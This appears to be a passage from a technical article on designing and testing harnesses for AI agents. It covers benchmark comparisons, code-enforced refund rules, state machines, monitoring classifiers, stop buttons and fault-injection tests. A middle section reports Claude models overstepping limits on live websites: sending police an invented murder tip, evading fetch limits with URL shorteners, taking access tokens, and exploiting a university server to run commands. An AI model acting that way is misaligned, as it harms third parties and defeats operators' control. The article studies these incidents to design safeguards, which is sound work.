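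Each score depends on both the model and the harness. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without, so GPT-6.2 Astra beats it by 2.5 points with an adapter and 20.5 without. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, 81.2%, but comparing that with the 100% GPT-6.2 Astra scored with an adapter would be comparing harnesses as much as models.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing the AGI era based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, when the standard harness gave 62.7%. But the 62.7% also came from a harness, which compares models through a shared, minimal interface. The 99.9% from the adapter shows what a customer using OpenAI's own features might get.

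ARC Prize has good reason to distrust specialised harnesses. The Decoder reported that, with a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness seems to have contained people's knowledge of one game. OpenAI's adapter uses general settings and did well on games that ARC Prize keeps private, so its gain more likely comes from better memory than from hints.

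A neutral interface isn't equally fair to every model. OpenAI trains its models with earlier reasoning kept in the history, so a harness that removes it may disadvantage them. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI's July results by saying that it avoids vendor-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, and publishing scores with and without those settings is better than choosing one.

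The gap also appears outside OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent kit, reported a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with an existing score of 30.16%. ARC Prize says its public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so the size of that gain depends on which games each run used.

A team that compares Claude and Gemini through a gateway is using something like the standard harness. If the gateway drops both models' reasoning, the test shows which model performs better without it. The other model might still be the better choice through its own API.

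### Rejecting a bad request or carrying on

Google's strict signature check and the silent loss of reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 show opposite ways an interface can handle a similar fault. The strict check was more useful to developers because failed requests alerted HelixML to its bug. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol looked like a poor player until OpenAI examined its attempts.

But a strict check can come too late to prevent harm, because the API can detect the damaged history only when the harness sends back a tool's result, and by then the refund has gone through. A harness that treats the 400 error as a failed turn and starts again could refund the customer twice. The harness should instead keep the record of the finished refund, repair the history and continue from there. With Gemini 3, it can also check that the first call in a response still has its signature before running any tools.

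Strict checks can also reject correct requests, as one report in the Gemini thread suggests. The developer can then do little except wait or switch models. The checks may not apply to everyone, either. For some models, Anthropic exempts older accounts from its check on edited histories, so a developer with such an account could test a harness thoroughly and still ship one that fails for a new customer.

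If Claude refuses a request and a fallback model takes over, the fallback can't read the first model's thinking. Rejecting the request for that reason would leave the user with no answer, which the fallback is meant to prevent, so Anthropic's API drops the thinking and continues. The response can list the dropped blocks in `input_transformations`, so a harness that reads this field can tell whether the model failed to use earlier information or received a history with blocks missing.

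Guessing what a malformed output meant is riskier than continuing without old reasoning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describes software that accepts a move as plain text or JSON. If the JSON is invalid, the harness asks the model again instead of searching the text for a move. This is sensible because a search could select ACTION3 from "ACTION3 would be a mistake". A gateway that tried to repair a malformed refund call could similarly issue the wrong refund.

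An API should therefore reject anything that could change which action runs or whether it runs, such as a result with no matching call or a forced call that the model doesn't support. It can reasonably continue without some old reasoning, as long as it reports the loss by default. It is inconvenient that Anthropic rejects `required` through LiteLLM, but the shop learns on the first request that it needs another way to make sure every complaint reaches the log.

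## Choosing what code must guarantee and testing it

An API can reject a tool result that doesn't match any tool call by comparing two identifiers. Code can also enforce a shop's rule "Never refund more than the customer paid" by comparing two numbers. Many of the shop's other rules are harder to check. Whether an agent has followed "Never promise what the shop can't deliver," for example, depends on what its sentences mean. For each rule, the developer has to choose between writing a check and relying on the model, then test whether the rule holds.

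### Three questions about a rule

1. Can code recognise a breach without judging what any text means?
2. Is a single breach costly?
3. Are legitimate exceptions rare?

If all three answers are yes, the rule belongs in code. Otherwise the developer should state it in the prompt, train the model on it if possible, and monitor how often the model breaks it.

Rewriting a rule can make it possible for code to check. For example, code can't recognise "excessive compensation", but it can recognise a voucher above $10. In a telecom task from Wang and colleagues, the customer needed a connection of at least 200 Mbps, and the last measurement was 27.5 Mbps. The model still called the tool that declares a task done, and the run ended. Code could have checked whether the connection was fast enough by comparing the two numbers.

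If a breach is costly and exceptions are common, the harness can hold the call for a person's approval instead of rejecting it.

The questions stand in for a comparison of costs. Enforcement pays when

N × b × L > N × e × K + M

N is the number of calls the rule applies to, b is the share that would break it if the developer relied only on a prompt to enforce it, and L is the loss from each breach. On the other side, e is the share of calls that the check would wrongly block, K is the cost of each wrong block, and M is the cost of writing and maintaining the check.

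Suppose the shop makes 10,000 refund calls a year, the model refunds more than the price in 0.5% of them, and each breach loses $40, for a total of $2,000. If staff approve a larger goodwill refund in 0.1% of cases, and each one the check wrongly blocks takes $5 of staff time, wrong blocks cost $50. A check that costs $500 is then worth having. A rule against refunds more than 30 days after delivery might not be worth enforcing in code. If 8% of refunds are reasonable exceptions, such as parcels that sat at a neighbour's house, wrong blocks cost $4,000 and the check loses money. Developers rarely know these figures in advance, but rough guesses are often enough to tell a worthwhile check from one that loses money.

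### Small error rates over many steps

If a model has probability p of keeping a learned rule at each step, and the steps are independent, it has probability pⁿ of keeping the rule for n steps. At 99.5% per step, the probability of keeping the rule for 100 steps is about 61%.

| Rule kept at each step | Clean after 3 steps | Clean after 20 steps | Clean after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.0% | 81.8% | 13.4% |
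| 99.5% | 98.5% | 90.5% | 36.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.8% | 98.0% |

The kettle refund takes three steps, so following the rule in 99.5% of steps might be tolerable. At that rate, a coding agent that takes 200 steps in a turn would break the rule at least once in 63% of its turns. To keep 99% of those turns free of violations, the model could break the rule at most once in about 20,000 steps.

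The calculation should count only steps where the model could break the rule. An agent that looks up 199 orders and makes one refund has one chance to overpay.

Steps in real runs aren't independent either. Wang and colleagues found that wrong progress reports clustered within runs, especially on tasks with several faults. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy also fell by a factor of at least 2.5 between the first and last fifths of the middle stage of a task. Clustering can make the share of clean runs much higher than the table suggests. If one run in 200 breaks the rule at every step and the others never do, the model keeps the rule at 99.5% of steps, and 99.5% of runs are clean, not the 37% expected if steps were independent.

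Across 10,000 refunds, a rule that holds 99.5% of the time has about 50 expected breaches, whether they are scattered or bunched together. A shop that pays for each breach should look at the total number of breaches, while a developer whose task is ruined by a single breach should look at the share of runs with no breach.

### Which layer enforces each guarantee

Part of each rule in the table passes the three questions, and the last column shows what the model still has to get right.

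| Guarantee | What enforces it | What remains learned |
|---|---|---|
| Output stops after a call | The server halts at the end token | Writing that token |
| Outside text can't create a message boundary | The software that converts text to tokens | Ignoring text that merely sounds like another speaker |
| Outside text can't add actions to a plan | The interpreter in a design like CaMeL | Reading the right values from the text |
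| A call has the right fields | Constrained decoding | Choosing the right values |
| Every call gets one matching result | The harness, and some vendors' APIs | Understanding the result |
| Reasoning comes back unaltered | The vendor's signature check | Reasoning correctly |
| A refund waits for the lookup | The harness | Planning the other calls in a sensible order |
| A retry doesn't pay twice | The payment system, using an idempotency key | Telling the customer what happened |
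| A large refund has a manager's approval | An approval service the agent can't alter | Explaining the request clearly |
| A turn ends as "finished" only if its checks pass | The harness | Doing the work |
| A turn can't run forever | The harness's limits | Using the steps well |
| Refunds never exceed the price | The harness or the payment system | Deciding whether a refund is the right remedy |

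Even the last row takes some care. A check that compares each refund with the price would let two $20.00 refunds through on a $38.00 order, because each is below $38.00. The code has to subtract earlier refunds, and also refunds that another call has started but not finished:

```
left = paid(7315) - refunded(7315) - reserved(7315)
if amount <= 0 or amount > left:  reject the call
otherwise:                        reserve the amount, then run the call
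```

The database has to calculate `left` and reserve the money in a single operation. If these are separate operations, two parallel calls can both read $38.00 before either reserves anything.

### A state machine for customer service

A developer can go further and put a whole business process into code. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for the retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Its agent, Thinker, represents each process as a state machine, a program with a fixed set of stages and fixed rules for moving between them. The model talks to the customer and requests each move.

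For a change such as a cancellation or return, the first call is only a dry run. The code checks the arguments and whether the shop allows the action, then returns a message for the customer to confirm. Applied to the kettle, it would look like this:

```
call       start refund, order 7315, 38.00     allowed, nothing paid yet
reply      "Shall I refund $38.00 to your card?"
customer   "Yes, please."
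call       next, explicitly_confirmed = true   $38.00 paid
```

How much the code guarantees varies from rule to rule.

| Shop rule | What Thinker's code does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer first | Hides all other tools until the customer is identified | Asks for an email address, or a name and postcode |
| Get confirmation before any change | Makes the first call a dry run | Reads the reply and marks it as a yes |
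| Change an order's address before its items | Adds a question about the address to the confirmation message | Asks it, and pauses the item change if necessary |

In the second row, the model sets `explicitly_confirmed` itself, so it could do so after inventing the customer's "Yes, please" unless the code also checked that a real message had arrived after the question. The third rule is mostly a well-timed reminder.

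Thinker raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.3% to 82.6%, and that of Llama 3.1 405B from 49.6% to 81.9%, averaged over five runs. The gap between the models shrank from 18.7 points to 0.7. Wu and colleagues also corrected faulty task instructions and improved the simulated customer, but the baselines had the same changes, so these don't explain the gain.

State machines may not explain all of it either. Thinker also removed clutter from the model's context, let the model make several calls per step, and gave it a better way to search for products. If a customer wanted the most expensive shoes in the same size, a second model turned the request into a database-style query, which ordinary code ran. The published comparison combines these changes, so it is better evidence for the whole design than for any one part. Both models date from 2024.

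Two experiments from 2026 isolate the effects of individual rules more clearly. In Li's tests, idempotency keys alone prevented most duplicate actions. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a stop rule enforced in code prevented early endings, but it left many tasks unfinished unless the harness also instructed the model to use defaults.

### When enforcement gets in the way

A state machine handles only the cases its developer foresaw. Suppose a customer received the kettle as a gift and wants half the refund paid to the friend who bought it. The flow has no stage for that, so an agent whose only refund tool is the flow can't help, even if it interprets the request correctly. The isolated planner in the CaMeL design had the same problem on computer tasks. A flow therefore needs a way to hand such cases to a person, and the shop should review them regularly, since a frequent one probably needs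 its own stage.

Constraints can also make the model's output worse, as strict formats did for some models on reasoning problems. The harm is easy to overlook because the harness reports fewer errors. For example, when a list of permitted values leaves out the right one, every call still passes the check.

Better models may make some rules unnecessary. In Thinker's results, adding structure raised the weaker model's score by 32.3 points and the stronger model's by 14.3. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since the simulated customer caused many of the remaining errors. Progress reports are a clearer example. GPT-6 Astra's reports were far more accurate than GPT-4.1's in the middle of a task, so a reminder written for the older model might now only take up space. But GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-4.1 on finished tasks. A new model can need different rules, and a developer who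 deletes the old ones without testing may not notice.

These objections apply mainly to rules that shape every step, such as a fixed conversation flow, a compulsory format or a repeated reminder. The refund limit does nothing until the model tries to overpay, so keeping it does little harm. When a new model arrives, the developer can run saved tasks with each rule set to record breaches without blocking them, using test services so that no money moves. A rule that shapes every step is a good candidate for removal if it is never breached in these runs, but a spending limit should stay even then, because a single breach could still be expensive.

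Code also has bugs, such as the one in Claude Code that treated automatic notices as keyboard input. A faulty check usually fails every time the same situation recurs, so it can do more damage than a model's occasional mistake, but it is also easier to reproduce and fix.

### What rules could have stopped on the live web

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. Most were forms of what Anthropic calls persistence. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this means that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. The cases show what rules about messages and calls can and can't prevent.

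| What Claude did | Rule the harness could enforce | Would it have prevented the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent police an invented tip about a murder | Hold every form submission for a person | Yes, if the harness detected the submission |
| Used URL shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool | Follow redirects in code and check each address | Yes, if the limits concerned which sites it could open |
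| Took access tokens from a property map's settings file and queried the server behind the map | Reject tokens that the harness didn't issue | Probably, but it might also stop the map from loading |
| Used a token from a public dashboard to query a state database without paying the fee | Reject tokens that the harness didn't issue | Probably, with the same drawback |
| Exploited a flaw on a university server to run commands there | No simple rule about the form of the request | No |

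Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out when it sent the tip. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the contact fields empty and submitted the form.

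The police form passes all three questions because code can usually recognise a submission, a false report to the police is harmful, and an agent being tested on random web pages has little need to submit forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its writer thought of. The harness could have allowed the agent to read pages and held every other action, which would have covered police forms even if nobody had thought of them. The check should examine the outgoing request as well as the click, because a script can submit a form without a visible button.

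The university case fails the first question. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis, but found a script on the same server that would return any file. It used the script to read the script's own code, found a flaw there, and sent a request that made the server run commands. Each of these steps can look like an ordinary web request. A list of approved sites might not help, since the agent had a legitimate reason to contact that university. A narrower tool could work if it sent only the analysis request and let the model fill in only the data.

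Changing what the model reads is a weaker remedy. In a study of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make clearer that Claude Mythos 5 wasn't in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but harness designers can't rely on a sentence such as "This is a live system" to stop a dangerous call.

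A harness that answers every attempt to stop with "Not finished" may also encourage the agent to persist. Letting the agent end its turn as "blocked", with a reason, gives it an acceptable alternative to getting around the obstacle. Nobody has shown that this option would have changed Claude's behaviour in these cases, but a developer could test it by comparing how often the agent uses workarounds with and without it.

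### Putting a learned judge in the harness

Anthropic's response combined code, classifiers and training. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing Claude's training. It also built tooling that, according to Bot Mutiny, blocked every described case in Anthropic's own tests. Passing such tests is a minimum, because they give no rate for cases nobody has found yet. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic also didn't publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs had these behaviours. The cases therefore can't provide a value for b in the cost comparison.

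Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment or aggressively probe it. If it flags an attempt, the software blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Code guarantees that a flagged call won't run, but the flagging itself is learned behaviour.

That combination can still help a lot. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden action at 0.5% of steps and the classifier misses 5% of the attempts. Forbidden actions then get through at 0.025% of steps, and 95% of 200-step runs contain none, compared with 37% without the classifier. This assumes that the classifier is no worse on the attempts that matter. The prompt-injection detector in Gupta and Tembey's study was much worse at spotting attacks that worked than attacks that failed, so a developer should measure the miss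 rate on actions the model actually attempted.

Cutting off network access gives a firmer guarantee, provided it is really off. Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in. The review did find that models had used misconfigurations in several sandboxes, though no outside systems were compromised. A developer can test the network block without a model by running a program inside the sandbox that tries to reach an outside address.

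### Asking the model to accept shutdown

Microsoft's draft rules, by contrast, describe how the model itself should behave. Microsoft AI released its 37-page *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026 and intends it to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must let a task fail if the only alternative is to get around a rule (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

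The duty to let a task fail addresses persistence directly. It would apply to the university server, where checking the form of the request wouldn't work, and to workarounds that nobody has thought of. But it fails the first question, because recognising a workaround requires understanding what a restriction was for. A model would have to learn this behaviour, and Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by.

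Shutdown is different because it works whatever the model outputs. A model produces output only when the harness calls it, so the harness can end the conversation by not calling it again. Stopping what the agent has already started is harder. A coding agent may have left a program running, scheduled a job for midnight or changed the harness's own files. A reliable stop button has to end those processes, cancel the jobs and revoke the agent's credentials, and it has to run from somewhere the agent has no write access.

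A model that accepts shutdown is still valuable, because it is less likely to look for gaps in those measures. But the developer should test the stop button against an agent that doesn't cooperate. A scripted agent that starts a background job just before someone presses it is enough for a first test.

### Testing guarantees with a scripted model

A structural guarantee has to hold whatever the model outputs, so the developer can test it by replacing the model with a script that deliberately produces the worst output. To test the refund limit, the script would request $38.01, a negative amount, $38.00 twice, and two refunds in one step. These tests are fast and inexpensive, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a good model to make a rare mistake. If the tests still pass with the check switched off, they aren't testing it.

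The history needs its own test, because a harness that changes old messages can damage later steps without causing an error:

1. Record a conversation with the awkward cases in it: text before a call, parallel calls, an amount such as 38.00, accented letters, slashes and an empty reasoning block.
2. Save the exact input and output of every step, as tokens if the developer runs the server and as raw messages if a vendor does.
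3. Stop the harness, start it again, and have it rebuild the history from storage.
4. Check that each new input begins with the whole of the previous input, followed by the model's output exactly as the model wrote it.
5. Report the first difference. Allow only changes that the design intends, such as a summary of a long history.

The test should run again whenever the template, gateway or vendor library changes. With a vendor's API, the developer can't see the final string, so a sudden drop in reused computation is a useful second signal.

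### Checking transcripts against invariants

An invariant is a statement that should be true of every transcript, however the conversation went. The shop could check these after each run:

```
each call           has exactly one result with its identifier
each refund         follows a successful lookup of the same order
each order          total refunded is at most the amount paid
each user message   has a matching entry in the harness's own record
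each question       no write starts before the reply to it arrives
each turn           has one recorded reason for ending
```

Code can check every line if the agent asks its questions through a tool. The checks work on live conversations as well as tests. Anthropic didn't discover the false police tip of July 18 until September 28. A nightly search for outgoing forms that no person had approved could have found it the next day.

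Other invariants depend on meaning, and Bi and colleagues built AgentScope to check them. It turns a transcript into a graph in which each step has a role, a purpose and an action. A language model then checks the graph for ten kinds of failure. One invariant is that each action should match the purpose stated just before it. An agent that decides to look up an order and then refunds it would break that invariant, even if both calls were valid.

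AgentScope records several possible faults with evidence for each, then selects the one that best explains the outcome, so that it doesn't attribute the failure to an early mistake the agent later corrected. Its accuracy was 28–54% on a set of failures that Bi and colleagues created. On the public Who&When dataset, it found the failing step in 25–78% of 126 automatically generated cases and in 22–34% of 58 hand-crafted ones. Models did worse without this structure. AgentScope still isn't accurate enough to decide alone whether a run passed, but it could help a person choose which transcripts to read first.

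Bi and colleagues took runs that had succeeded, introduced a specific kind of fault at a chosen step, and made sure that it caused the task to fail. A developer can test a checker the same way, because the fault's type and step are known in advance.

### Missing, late and duplicate results

A harness also has to handle faults in the services it calls. To test this, the developer puts a small program between the harness and a test copy of the payment system, and the program interferes with one result at a time.

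| Fault | How to create it | What the harness must do | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing result | Let the refund go through, then discard the reply | Return "Outcome unknown" and keep the original idempotency key | Check the order before trying again |
| Late result | Hold the reply until the harness has timed out and retried | Match it to the original call and pay nothing more | Correct anything it told the customer |
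| Duplicate result | Deliver the same reply twice | Put one copy in the history and log the other | Nothing |

The kettle refund has two tool calls, so these faults give six tests, and stopping the harness at each of the same points adds more. The most revealing test stops the harness just after the payment system has paid but before the harness has saved the result. When the harness restarts, its history contains a refund call with no outcome, just as it would if the refund had never happened.

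The test should count the payments in the payment system, because the agent's closing message may be wrong. For every fault in the table, the correct total is one payment of $38.00. Another test should deliver the late result after the customer has sent a new message, because a harness that appends each result to the history as it arrives would put this one in the wrong place.

### How many runs are enough

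Developers can test each fault in the harness column of that table with only a few runs, as long as a scripted model covers every path through the code. The model column describes learned behaviour, so they have to repeat those tests to estimate how often each behaviour occurs.

A clean record says less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

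f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For a shop that makes 10,000 refunds a year, 300 clean runs are consistent with as many as 100 bad refunds a year. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the developer would need 473 runs with only that one failure to bring it back to 1%. Choosing the number of runs beforehand matters because a developer who keeps testing until the results look good will underestimate the failure rate.

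The runs also have to differ from one another. Wang and colleagues collected 50,400 checkpoints in their scripted tests by repeating 12 scenarios, so they treated the scenario as the unit when they calculated their margins of error. Suppose the shop repeats 12 complaints 25 times each and sees no failure in 300 runs. If each complaint either always or never causes a failure, the shop has run only 12 tests, and up to 22% of its customers' complaints could still cause a failure. Running 300 different complaints from the shop's own records once each would be a much better test for the same price.
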